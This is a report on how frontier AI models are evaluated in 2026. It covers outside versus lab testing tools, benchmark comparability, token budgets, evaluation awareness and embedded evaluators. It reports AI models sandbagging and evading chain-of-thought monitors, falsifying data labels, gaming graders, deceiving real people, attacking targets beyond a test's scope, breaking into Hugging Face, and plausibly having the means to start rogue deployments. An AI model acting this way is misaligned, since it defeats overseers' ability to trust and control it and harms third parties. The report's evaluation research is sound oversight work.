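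Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI had not seen a model target real people in this way before, but it could not tell to what extent the agent believed it was still in a simulation. Most of the activity came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so it can't be used to estimate how often such an attempt would succeed.

### When a test becomes too easy

Apollo Research tests whether models could sabotage AI research, an ability that would matter if developers relied on AI to do that research. In April 2025, it instructed o3 to carry out sabotage in controlled AI-development settings and measured how well it did. By February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex had near-perfect scores and beat the human baselines. In October, Gemini 4 Argon's results were close to the limit of what the tests can measure, which made Apollo Research less confident about the limits of the model's abilities.

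When models score near the maximum on a test, the test can still show that a model has at least the ability it measures, but not how much further that ability goes or which of two top-scoring models is more dangerous. It also cannot track further progress, because a much stronger model would get almost the same score.

Apollo's conclusions have become weaker as models have improved. In December 2025, it judged GPT-5.2 unlikely to be capable of causing catastrophic harm through scheming. In its public summaries for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, it reported only that it had found no evidence of substantially higher risk than from the models it compared them with. A series of such comparisons puts no upper limit on risk, because each model could be a little more dangerous than the last.

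AISI's token limit keeps an easy test useful by lowering scores enough to compare models, but it understates what they can do with more tokens. The alternative is to write harder tests. AISI is building ranges with active monitoring and defences, which would also be more like the networks that real attackers face.

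## Why can methods developed outside the labs reach more users?

Three groups use a testing method. Evaluators and researchers run it on models. Officials, journalists and business customers rely on the results. Developers have their models tested with it, sometimes without having asked. A method can reach one group but not another. For example, many people read METR's time horizon results, but nobody outside METR can easily repeat the original test because it includes private tasks.

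A method developed outside the labs may spread further than a lab's own because it has to work on many companies' models and its makers can publish it without exposing a product. Other labs and governments may also trust it more than a tool from one of the labs. It can give everyone a common measure for comparing companies. Some outside methods have all of these advantages, but a lab's method can sometimes match them.

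### How many people use the outside tools

Inspect, the testing software that AISI released in 2024, has the best adoption figures. In 2026, pepy.tech, which counts downloads of Python software, showed 115.5 million total downloads of *inspect-ai*, with 3.7 million in the latest 30 days. But its breakdown by version implies about 24 million over the latest quarter, or 8 million a month. The number of people using Inspect probably doesn't vary that much. Automated systems often download a fresh copy every time they run, so a few large users can change the total by millions.

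The number of contributors is a better sign of real interest, and AISI counted more than 240 in June 2026. But a small team still does most of the work. According to Ecosyste.ms' *inspect-ai* page, 155 accounts had proposed changes to the code by about September 2025, and three of them had made 1,000 of the 1,613 proposals. Two of the three appear to belong to JJ Allaire, who created Inspect.

Inspect Evals, the shared collection of more than 200 tests, gets about 456,000 downloads a month, according to PyPI Stats' *Best Alternatives to inspect-ai*, though this count also includes automated traffic. Its maintainers wrote on Manifund in 2025 that AISI, METR, RAND and CAISI all used it. CAISI built its version of Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, from the copy in Inspect Evals, so one government was reusing another's work.

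The evidence that labs use Inspect is weaker. Husain (2025), in *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals*, names Anthropic, DeepMind and "Grok" (xAI's model) as adopters. Husain teaches a course on evaluation and had just hosted Allaire as a guest lecturer, so the list may have come from Allaire. The list also doesn't show how much of their testing the labs do with Inspect.

Other outside work has spread on a smaller scale. AISI used MALT, METR's collection of agent transcripts, to test how reliably different monitors detect bad behaviour, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). METR's time-horizon chart covers models from seven developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

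### Tests that work on many companies' models

An evaluator that works with several developers needs tests that run on all their models. A developer's staff mostly test their own models, and can build tests around the company's own systems. Anthropic's CoBench, for example, gives a model a snapshot of the company's code, logs, internal messages and documents from a past date, and asks it to find the cause of a problem that Anthropic's engineers later solved.

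CoBench is probably closer to real AI research than most public tests, because its problems are real. But another company can't run it without Anthropic's internal records, and Anthropic would have to send those records to a competitor to test the competitor's closed model. CoBench therefore can't easily become a common industry test.

Outside groups can also make tests that only one company uses. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examines the chemistry and biology benchmarks in the developers' spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

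| Test | Makers | Developers that reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | SecureBio | All three |
| Parts of LAB-Bench | FutureHouse | All three |
| Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy | Outside researchers | Google DeepMind |
| Long-form biorisk questions | Gryphon Scientific, OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Gryphon Scientific, OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Long-form virology tasks | SecureBio | Anthropic |
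| Creative biology | SecureBio | Anthropic |
| Bioweapons knowledge questions | Deloitte | Anthropic |
| Short-horizon computational biology | Faculty.ai, Anthropic | Anthropic |

All nine tests have at least one outside developer, but only two appear in all three reports. SecureBio made one test that appears in all three and two that only Anthropic reported. Anthropic used one of those two, along with the Faculty.ai tasks, to check whether a model could substantially speed up advanced or state-scale biological research, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

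Published papers describe both of the widely used tests and give human scores for them. Deloitte's 33 questions are private, and three of the other tests came out of work with a single developer. Publication probably helped, but it was not enough by itself, because researchers had also published the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy and only Google DeepMind reported results on it.

### Publishing without exposing a product

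A public institute or nonprofit has no unreleased model to protect and no product that competitors could copy. AISI could release Inspect under an MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or resell the code. According to OpenUK, a British open-source organisation, AISI chose this approach to build trust and encourage people to take part. METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, so other researchers can check how it calculates a time horizon from test runs, even though they don't have all the tasks.

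Developers have more reason than outside evaluators to keep their methods confidential. Anthropic, for example, tracks how much AI is speeding up its own research, but it removed many of the indicators from the public version of its August 2026 risk report because they are sensitive, so readers of that version cannot adopt them.

Outside evaluators lose some of this freedom when they rely on a developer's information. For its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, METR used scores that Anthropic supplied for 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. It also used a source it could not disclose, which made it more confident about the upper limit of the model's abilities. Other evaluators can't repeat METR's method, though they can learn from its conclusion.

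Outside groups have the greatest advantage in tests of internal work such as AI research, where a lab's best material is too sensitive to share. Their advantage is much smaller in tests of general knowledge or behaviour, because a lab can publish a test as freely as anyone if it contains nothing confidential.

### Petri, a testing tool from a lab

Anthropic's Petri is the best counterexample to the claim that methods developed outside the labs reach more users. Petri is an open-source tool, released in October 2025, that uses one model to test another. A tester writes a short instruction describing a situation. An "auditor" model then acts it out by playing the users and simulating the target model's tools. A "judge" model reads the transcripts and scores them for behaviour such as deception or cooperation with harmful requests.

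Within a few months of its release, Anthropic's tool Petri had reached a rival developer and a government institute. By the time of the release, Anthropic had tried Petri on 14 leading models, using 111 starting instructions. It had also used the tool in a collaboration with OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0*, published in January 2026, added 70 scenarios and new measures to make the tests more realistic. By then AISI was using Petri in its research, and the tool later became a major part of its tests of whether models tend to sabotage AI research.

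Petri's history weakens two of the arguments for outside methods. The tool worked on other companies' models from the start, and AISI adopted it even though it came from Anthropic. A developer can also use its own tool on every model it releases, as Anthropic has done with Petri since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In May 2026, Anthropic handed development of its tool Petri to Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that develops Inspect with AISI. Anthropic said the move would help keep Petri independent of any lab, so that people across the industry would see its results as neutral and credible. Anthropic's decision to give up control of its own tool is good evidence that neutrality matters, but it doesn't show how many people had avoided Petri while Anthropic ran it.

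Meridian now maintains Petri 3, which requires Inspect. The Inspect Evals collection includes dangerous-capability tests from Google DeepMind, according to Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026). In both cases a lab made the method and an outside group distributes it. If users mainly care that no competitor controls a tool, who owns it now matters more than who wrote it.

### Comparing companies

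A common measure is useful to people who rely on test results, because one developer's score means little without other developers' scores to compare it with. But the scores are comparable only if everyone runs the same test in the same way.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all reported results on SecureBio's virology test in spring 2025, but they used different versions. OpenAI asked its models to pick one correct answer from a list, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio's recommended version is much harder because the model must identify every correct answer. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The improvement probably didn't show on the easier version because both models were already near the limit of what it could measure.

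Google DeepMind also used the easier multiple-choice format and left out the human scores. Adding those scores wouldn't completely solve the problem, because SecureBio's virologists took the harder version. Comparing their average of 22% with a multiple-choice score would exaggerate the model's lead.

Small software changes can also affect scores. In 2026, Anthropic updated its version of the virology test to support newer models' settings. Claude Mythos 5 scored 56% on the old version and 59% on the updated one, while Claude Opus 5 scored 59% and then 55%, so their order reversed. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful. By the same reasoning, the gap between Mythos 5.1's 58% in Anthropic's test and the roughly 54% that SecureBio reported for GPT-5.6 Sol is weak evidence of a difference between those models.

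Anthropic has also adapted another outside measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI produces by combining many benchmark results into one number for each model. Anthropic uses its own version, with internal benchmark results, to check whether its models are improving faster than before. Epoch's method has therefore reached another user, but Anthropic warns that its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones.

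For the time horizon, METR avoids this problem by running the test itself, on its own tasks. That makes it easier to compare companies, but it limits how many models METR can cover. METR doesn't promise a complete record, and its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon. Its contribution to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 system card doesn't include one either. A test that developers run themselves can cover every new model, but their versions of it may come to differ.

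### A standard for reporting results

Developers could still use different versions of a test if they described them clearly. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for doing so. Its contributors come from METR, SecureBio, Stanford and the research organisation GovAI, and they consulted 23 experts, some of them at the leading AI companies. STREAM covers chemistry and biology benchmarks. It asks a report to explain:

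- which threat the test relates to, with an example question
- how the makers wrote and marked the test, and any changes to the usual version
- which model the developer tested, with which safeguards, and how it elicited the model's full ability
- the scores, their uncertainty and a human comparison
- what the developer concluded, and what evidence would have changed its mind.

STREAM has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, so no test has to meet more than 23. If a detail would be dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish that body's statement instead. The standard measures only how well a developer reports a test, so a badly designed test could still get full marks.

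Reed and colleagues compared the three spring 2025 reports with STREAM. The best-documented test in OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, compared with 11 of 23 for Anthropic's and 5 of 19 for Google DeepMind's. No report included an example question or a full account of elicitation. But between them, the reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, so the developers could improve a lot by copying each other.

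These reports came out before STREAM existed, so the scores measure the problem but not whether developers have adopted the standard. Later reports are also hard to use as evidence of adoption. For example, Anthropic's September 2026 system card gives the virologists' average score, as STREAM recommends, but Anthropic had already done that in 2025.

Governments are working on similar advice. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, ISED, a Canadian government department, asks evaluators to state the purpose of a test and document its metrics, datasets and procedures. The post is part of a series that also involves the EU, France and Singapore. If governments required such reporting in contracts or regulation, it could spread to developers that would not adopt it voluntarily.

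### Where labs reach further

Some methods reach the public fastest when a developer builds them into its product. Anthropic screens all traffic to Claude Fable 5.1 with a probe, a small program that checks the model's activations for signs of hacking. When the probe flags an exchange, a second model helps decide whether to block it. Users don't have to download the probe or know about it. An outside researcher could publish a better probe, but no Fable user would benefit until Anthropic installed it.

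The probe is a safeguard whose results Fable's customers never see, so it doesn't help anyone compare models. For anyone who cares mainly about how many people a method protects, it is still a strong argument for working inside a lab. The probe also requires access to activations, which outside evaluators rarely have for closed models.

Outside evaluators are also limited by computing power, which is why OpenAI ran the gpt-oss training experiment itself. In the Mythos 5.1 assessment, METR ran only three tests of its own alongside the 212 benchmark scores from Anthropic. An outside evaluator may develop an excellent method but lack the resources to use it on every important model.

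Outside tools also need maintenance, which is hard to fund. In 2025 the team behind Inspect Evals asked AISI to pay for the equivalent of three full-time staff, up from 1.5, but ended up with enough money for only 1.2. Users at AISI and CAISI had complained that some tests crashed or failed without anyone noticing, so they had to run their own checks. Donors on Manifund gave $50,000 to cover the gap. Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, now maintains the collection and accepts code only from contributors it has already approved. That may improve quality, but it makes it harder for new people to contribute.

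Secrecy limits outside methods as well. METR will run its private tasks on an open model only through a provider that promises not to keep the data. Thousands of people can still read the results of a secret test, and other groups can copy the general method, as AISI and Lyptus Research did for hacking. But their figures shouldn't be plotted on METR's chart, because the tasks are different.

### Is outside origin the reason these methods spread?

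The adoption figures show that many people use outside methods. They don't show that people chose them because they came from outside.

There is good reason to doubt that Inspect reached more users because it was developed outside the labs. METR's Vivaria and Apollo Research's earlier software also came from outside the labs, yet both organisations replaced them with Inspect, and outside origin can't explain that choice. Apollo Research gave practical reasons for switching, including that its needs overlapped with AISI's. When METR (2026) described its move, it called Inspect "widely-adopted".

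Inspect was also free and well supported, and a government paid for much of its development. Allaire had already founded RStudio, a company whose software is popular with data scientists. Once AISI, METR and Apollo were all using Inspect, other evaluators had a further reason to adopt it, because they could share tests without rewriting them. A lab could have provided most of these advantages, but competitors might have worried that the lab would change or withdraw the software for commercial reasons.

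Petri may eventually provide better evidence, because its owner changed while its purpose stayed the same. If more developers start using it now that Meridian runs it, that would suggest that neutrality made a difference. The comparison would still be imperfect, because version 3 also made the software easier to adapt.

Developing a method outside the labs probably matters most when competitors or governments have to accept the result, especially if one group can run the same test on everyone's models with ordinary access. It matters less for general software, where a lab can publish a good tool or give it to a neutral maintainer. If a method depends on a model's internals or a company's private records, the model's developer will usually reach more users than an outsider would, unless it gives outsiders the same access.

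## How far can the results be trusted?

Even a test that every developer runs can give the wrong idea of a model. An agent that breaks into a practice network without cheating clearly has the ability, but failure is harder to interpret. The agent may lack the ability, it may have failed on purpose, or the testers may have given it poor tools, too few tokens or too little time. Propensity evaluations can also mislead because a model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would with real users.

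### Stopping the model too early

Most agent tests end a run after a fixed number of tokens. To find out how much this limit matters, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment, mostly at AISI, for *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, up to 100 tasks from each of five public benchmarks. Every model used the same simple scaffold, which replaced older parts of a long run with a summary. Each model attempted each task ten times and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In five of the ten attempts, it was told whether each answer was right.

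The table shows how much the average score rose between the largest budget that published tests typically use and the study's own limit.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
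| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied a lot between models, and FrontierMath had only 12 problems. The two software benchmarks gained little because their usual budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens on those same benchmarks raised performance by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, so a larger budget would have wasted money.

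The study also used results from AISI's hacking tests, which brought the total to 12 models. Models solved about 8% of the short hacking tasks only when given a budget of 10 million tokens or more. No model finished "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network, with fewer than 30 million. AISI found that agents need more tokens for tasks that take people longer, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first.

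The token limit therefore has a large effect on time horizons. For the best recent models, AISI estimates that the 80% horizon for hacking is roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is especially rough because few of AISI's tasks take that long. Newer models also gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. A difference that large would shorten a doubling time of eight months to five. AISI's published doubling time of 4.7 months came from tests with the lower limit, so it probably understates how fast hacking ability is growing.

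Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets and whether it is told which answers are right. On Humanity's Last Exam, further attempts added 9 points without feedback and 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right. Such feedback is realistic for a hacker, who can see whether an attack worked, but much less so for someone who asks a hard factual question and can't check the answer.

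Runs with large token budgets are expensive, so AISI is trying to predict their results from cheaper ones. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* reports that 20 runs of at most 1 million tokens each were enough to tell successive generations of models apart. But these runs could not easily be used to predict which new tasks a new model would solve, and those tasks matter most for safety.

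Evaluators also run out of time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes AISI's tests of whether the model could evade monitoring. AISI did not finish the tests in which Astra works as an agent, so it drew no conclusion about how well monitors would catch Astra in practice.

### Failing on purpose

More tokens will not help if the model is sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. Models have done this in contrived tests. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* describes GPT-5 underperforming to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. Apollo Research's scenarios give the model a reason to fail, so they show that sandbagging is possible, but not how often it happens in ordinary tests.

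OpenAI tested whether it could detect sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on a test. It told GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol to do badly on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, and both models' accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. Another model, acting as a monitor, checked their chains of thought for signs of sandbagging. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, the monitor still caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors, but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that sandbagged covertly.

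Astra was following instructions, so the experiment isn't evidence that it sandbags on its own initiative. But the experiment does make a search that finds no sandbagging much less reassuring. Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging in Claude Opus 4.6, but it also acknowledged that subtle sandbagging that the model never mentions "could easily go undetected", in a passage quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*.

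### Why a high score can mislead

Reward hacking and contamination, by contrast, make scores too high. Cheating greatly affected METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its effect is often much smaller. After releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic improved its cheating detector and found 11 more cases on BrowseComp, a web search test, in which a team of agents had reached the answer in an unintended way. When Anthropic blocked the leaked answers and reran those problems, the agents still solved eight, and the overall score fell from 86.8% to 86.6%.

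Leaked answers are harder to correct for, since nobody can remove them from a trained model. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published in April 2026, compares models on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 40.7 and Meta's own Muse Spark scored 15.8. When Meta's staff read the transcripts, Claude and Gemini seemed to be recalling winning solutions in some of the competitions. Meta has an obvious interest in this explanation and did not estimate how much of the gap it accounts for, but the comparison is clearly less informative than it looks.

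A high rate of misbehaviour can be just as misleading if the testers more or less asked the model to misbehave. Harry Mayne, an Oxford researcher, told Transformer for its article *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* that "scheming requires intent", so the model must act of its own accord. If a model deceives people after being prompted to pursue its goal at all costs, the test shows that it can deceive, but not how often it would do so without that prompt.

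### When an early warning fails

Some tests measure a simpler ability in the hope of getting early warning of a dangerous one. For example, Apollo tested GPT-4o in 2024 for self-knowledge and reasoning about others' beliefs, both of which scheming requires. In December 2024, Apollo published tests of scheming itself, such as the goal-conflict scenarios it gave o1.

In *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025), Apollo Research checked whether results on its earlier tests would have predicted results on its later ones. It ran 22 models 100 times on every test in both sets. The predictive power was low to medium, depending on the analysis. Apollo also looked for pairs of cut-off scores that could serve as an alarm, where no model below the first cut-off on the earlier tests would exceed the second on the later ones. Most of the pairs that worked were too loose to be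 useful.

The hardest versions of the early tests gave the model no hints or misled it. In one test, a model has to write an email containing a word that a hidden filter blocks, so it has to notice the filter and change it. The easy version tells the model that the filter exists and where to find its list of blocked words. Without that hint, even very capable models often didn't check for a filter and scored zero. Because they failed by missing one odd trick, their scores are weak evidence about whether they could scheme.

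Apollo calls this study small and less rigorous. The scheming tests were also imperfect because they measured willingness as well as ability. Apollo advises testing the dangerous ability directly wherever possible.

### Evaluation awareness in Apollo's assessments

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, has become the main obstacle to measuring how models behave. A model that recognises a test of honesty may be honest only because of the test. Evaluation awareness matters less for capability evaluations, since recognising a virology test does not give a model the answers.

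In September 2025, Apollo Research found strong evaluation awareness and evidence of sandbagging in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's replies to safety researchers sometimes included open objections, such as "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening" (Fortune, 2025). The tests were partly at fault, and the evaluators themselves described one as "somewhat clumsy".

Five months later, Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because, according to *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, the model recognised tests too often for the results to mean anything. The article criticises Anthropic for treating this as a footnote. The criticism seems fair, because a leading evaluator had looked for signs of scheming and could not say whether the model was safe.

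Meta's Muse Spark then showed the highest rate of evaluation awareness that Apollo had seen. Meta's follow-up analysis found that 17.6% of Muse Spark's samples on public benchmarks included a statement that it might be in a test, compared with 1.0% on Meta's unpublished tests. The model's training data may have included text about the public tests, or the unpublished tests may have been more realistic.

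Meta also checked whether Muse Spark behaved differently when it voiced suspicion, and found a clear difference in three of 20 evaluations. One of them, AbstentionBench, includes questions that a model should decline to answer because it lacks the information. Muse Spark correctly declined 82% of the time when it voiced suspicion and 57% when it did not. Suspicion may not have caused the better behaviour, since the more obvious trick questions might prompt both suspicion and a correct refusal. None of the three evaluations concerned dangerous capabilities.

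Apollo's results for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, look excellent at first. In a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. The 95% intervals, about 0.11% to 0.27% for Astra and 27% to 46% for Sol, are too far apart for chance to explain the difference.

But Astra also voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning-length setting and in 50.6% at the highest. The older GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of samples at the first setting. Apollo had only three days with Astra and could read its chain of thought on only two. It had no access to Sol's chain of thought, so it could not check whether awareness had risen between the two models whose behaviour it was comparing.

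OpenAI reports that Apollo does not consider the low rates substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. Astra may be much better behaved than Sol, or it may have recognised that it was being tested. With more time, Apollo could have varied the scenario to test the two explanations.

Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon posed a similar problem in October. It misbehaved less than its predecessors but remarked on tests more, and it sometimes wrote its chain of thought as if others would read it. When Apollo asked whether it was in an evaluation, it wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought" and reasoned about being honest both there and in its final answer. Evaluators hope to see honest reasoning, but it reveals less if the model wrote it for them.

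These assessments cannot be combined into a single trend, because Apollo changed its tests between models and often did not publish a rate. But in about a year, Apollo went from treating models' awareness of being tested as a complication to citing it as a reason for drawing no conclusion.

### What zero failures can rule out

Suppose a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

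(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

After 100 clean runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Apollo also ran Astra 20,000 times with prompts that explained the harm false labels would do, and Astra falsified no labels. That lowers the upper limit to 3 / 20,000, or 0.015%. At that rate, a model that did a million such tasks would falsify labels in about 150 of them. To rule out a rate of one in a million, Apollo would need about three million clean runs.

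This calculation assumes that the model behaves in the test as it would in real use. Now suppose it recognises the test in a share *a* of the runs and behaves well in those runs for that reason. Only the other (1 − *a*)*n* runs say anything about its behaviour when it thinks nobody is testing it, so the limit becomes

*p* ≈ 3 / ((1 − *a*)*n*)

If *a* is 50%, the limit for 20,000 runs doubles from 0.015% to 0.03%. If *a* is 99%, only 200 runs count and the limit is 1.5%, a hundred times the original. If the model recognises every run, the result sets no limit, and another 20,000 runs of the same scenario would not help.

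Evaluators do not know how often a model changes its behaviour because it recognises a test. The share of runs in which the model says it is being tested may be an underestimate, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, or an overestimate, because it can mention the test and then act as it would have anyway. Running one scenario many times also gives little evidence about other scenarios. AISI points out that a sophisticated model might commit sabotage only when it was confident of success, and that AISI's tests might never make it that confident.

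Models that suspect they are being tested do not always behave better. *Models may behave worse when eval aware* argues that the effect depends on what the model thinks the test is for. In AISI's simulated hacking exercises, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled out internet access. Astra often considered that the whole setting might be fake. AISI could not tell whether Astra would have held back if it had believed the targets were real.

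*Scheming evals mislead in both directions* found that models act about the same whether they think they are in a test or in real use. But it also found that automated detectors of these beliefs are so unreliable that this result is in doubt. For now, an evaluator can't simply adjust a score up or down to account for a model's awareness of being tested.

### What might make the results more trustworthy

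The easiest remedy is to let evaluators read the full chain of thought. They can then count the runs in which a model mentions a test and compare its behaviour in those runs with its behaviour in the rest, as Meta did. But this method is becoming less reliable. AISI found that Astra followed instructions about how to word its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could also solve much harder maths problems without written reasoning. A model with these abilities can more easily avoid writing that it suspects a test.

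White-box methods instead look for evaluation awareness inside the model. Anthropic has a tool that translates a model's activations into text, and in one analysis the translations showed signs of this awareness 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned it. Evaluators can also change a model's beliefs about being tested and observe how it behaves. Removing test-related reasoning from o3 nearly doubled its rate of covert misbehaviour, and Apollo Research adds that inserting such reasoning lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. When Anthropic suppressed internal signs of awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

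This is the best evidence that awareness changes behaviour, because the experimenters changed the awareness and kept the task the same. However, suppressing part of a model's internal state may have other effects, so the altered model is not a perfect guide to how the normal one would behave.

Testing earlier checkpoints could help because models seem to become more aware of being tested as training goes on. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about Apollo's work with OpenAI, reports that the rate of awareness rose from 2% at an early checkpoint of one model to 20.6% at a late one. An early checkpoint may therefore behave more naturally in a test, but customers won't use that version, and later training might remove its bad habits or add new ones. Testing several checkpoints is most useful, because if misbehaviour falls just as awareness rises, evaluators have reason to doubt the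 improvement.

More realistic tests would give the model fewer signs that it is being tested, but they are difficult to build from scratch. When AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox on its research platform, the agent worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator, despite AISI's initial countermeasures.

OpenAI instead took 54,218 real tasks that its staff had given to its coding agent, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each redo the last step with simulated tools. A judge model then compared Astra's simulated runs with the originals and mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated runs, far less often than in Apollo's tests, though the tasks and settings were different.

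Astra took about half as many seriously misaligned actions, such as using a password without permission, as Sol did. The gap was slightly larger in the tasks where neither model mentioned a test, so stated awareness of being tested does not explain the improvement. This is better evidence than Apollo could get in three days, but it covers ordinary office coding, where a model seldom has much to gain from deceiving anyone. Gathering it also requires a large collection of private conversations, which outside evaluators can use only if a developer gives them access.

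## What changes when evaluators work inside the company?

An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator whose staff work inside a developer, with access to its internal systems and records. METR's staff began an assessment at Anthropic in August 2026, and OpenAI signed agreements with four groups in November. Embedded staff can read material that a tester of a released model never sees, such as training records, transcripts of the company's own agents at work, and results for unreleased models.

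### What a test of the finished model misses

A pre-deployment test comes at the end of a model's development, but some problems start much earlier. In reinforcement learning, for example, a grader (usually a program or another model) scores the work, and the model may learn to get high scores instead of doing the task properly. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions joint work with OpenAI on this problem. As training went on, models could increasingly favour the grader's preferences over users' instructions, and even over what OpenAI's leadership had said it wanted.

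A tester who gets only the final version of a model may notice a habit but can't see where it came from. Someone with the training records and a series of checkpoints can look for when the habit appeared and which rewards encouraged it, early enough for the developer to change the training.

Tests before release also miss the developer's own use of the model, which staff may run as an agent for months before the public gets it. A test of the model alone measures only its abilities, but whether the agent could do serious harm also depends on which systems it can reach, who watches it and how quickly they would react.

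This argument became much harder to dismiss in 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test. METR helped investigate, and its staff read thousands of log entries on company laptops, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). From late August, new cases of agents exceeding their instructions came to light every week or two. The Ukrainian report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes how these cases strengthened calls for independent checks.

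The harm at Hugging Face came from testing, so a review of what customers could do with the model would not have covered it. Embedded evaluators might not have prevented it either. AISI ran its own tests on its own systems, and its agents still acted against real people in July. But an evaluator inside OpenAI could at least have asked beforehand what the agents could reach and read the logs without waiting for an invitation.

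### The Frontier Risk Report

METR had already tried to assess the risk from companies' internal use of AI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. METR assessed the companies' use of AI as a whole instead of one model at a time, and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company was about to release a model.

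Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. Each also supplied unpublished information about what these models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast it was progressing. METR also used its own tests of public models, published documents such as system cards, and findings from a red-teaming exercise, in which testers act as attackers, inside Anthropic.

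METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its unpublished information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report from what was left. The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

METR wanted to know whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence much as a detective would:

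- **Means** covers the harmful actions that agents are capable of.
- **Motive** covers whether they might attempt such actions.
- **Opportunity** covers whether an attempt could succeed against the company's safeguards.

An outside tester with a public model can study means and, less reliably, motive. Opportunity depends on the company's security and monitoring, so METR could not have assessed it without the companies' help.

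METR concluded that agents in February and March plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make one that could survive a serious effort to find it and shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months and tentatively planned a second exercise for late 2026.

METR used the cautious word "plausibly" and did not report that any company had found a rogue deployment. The pilot's terms also limited what the public could learn. A company could leave at any point before it approved the disclosures without anyone outside finding out, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. Companies could also remove or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that the pilot could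 not provide robust accountability, and that its need for good relations with the companies affected the terms.

### The September pledges

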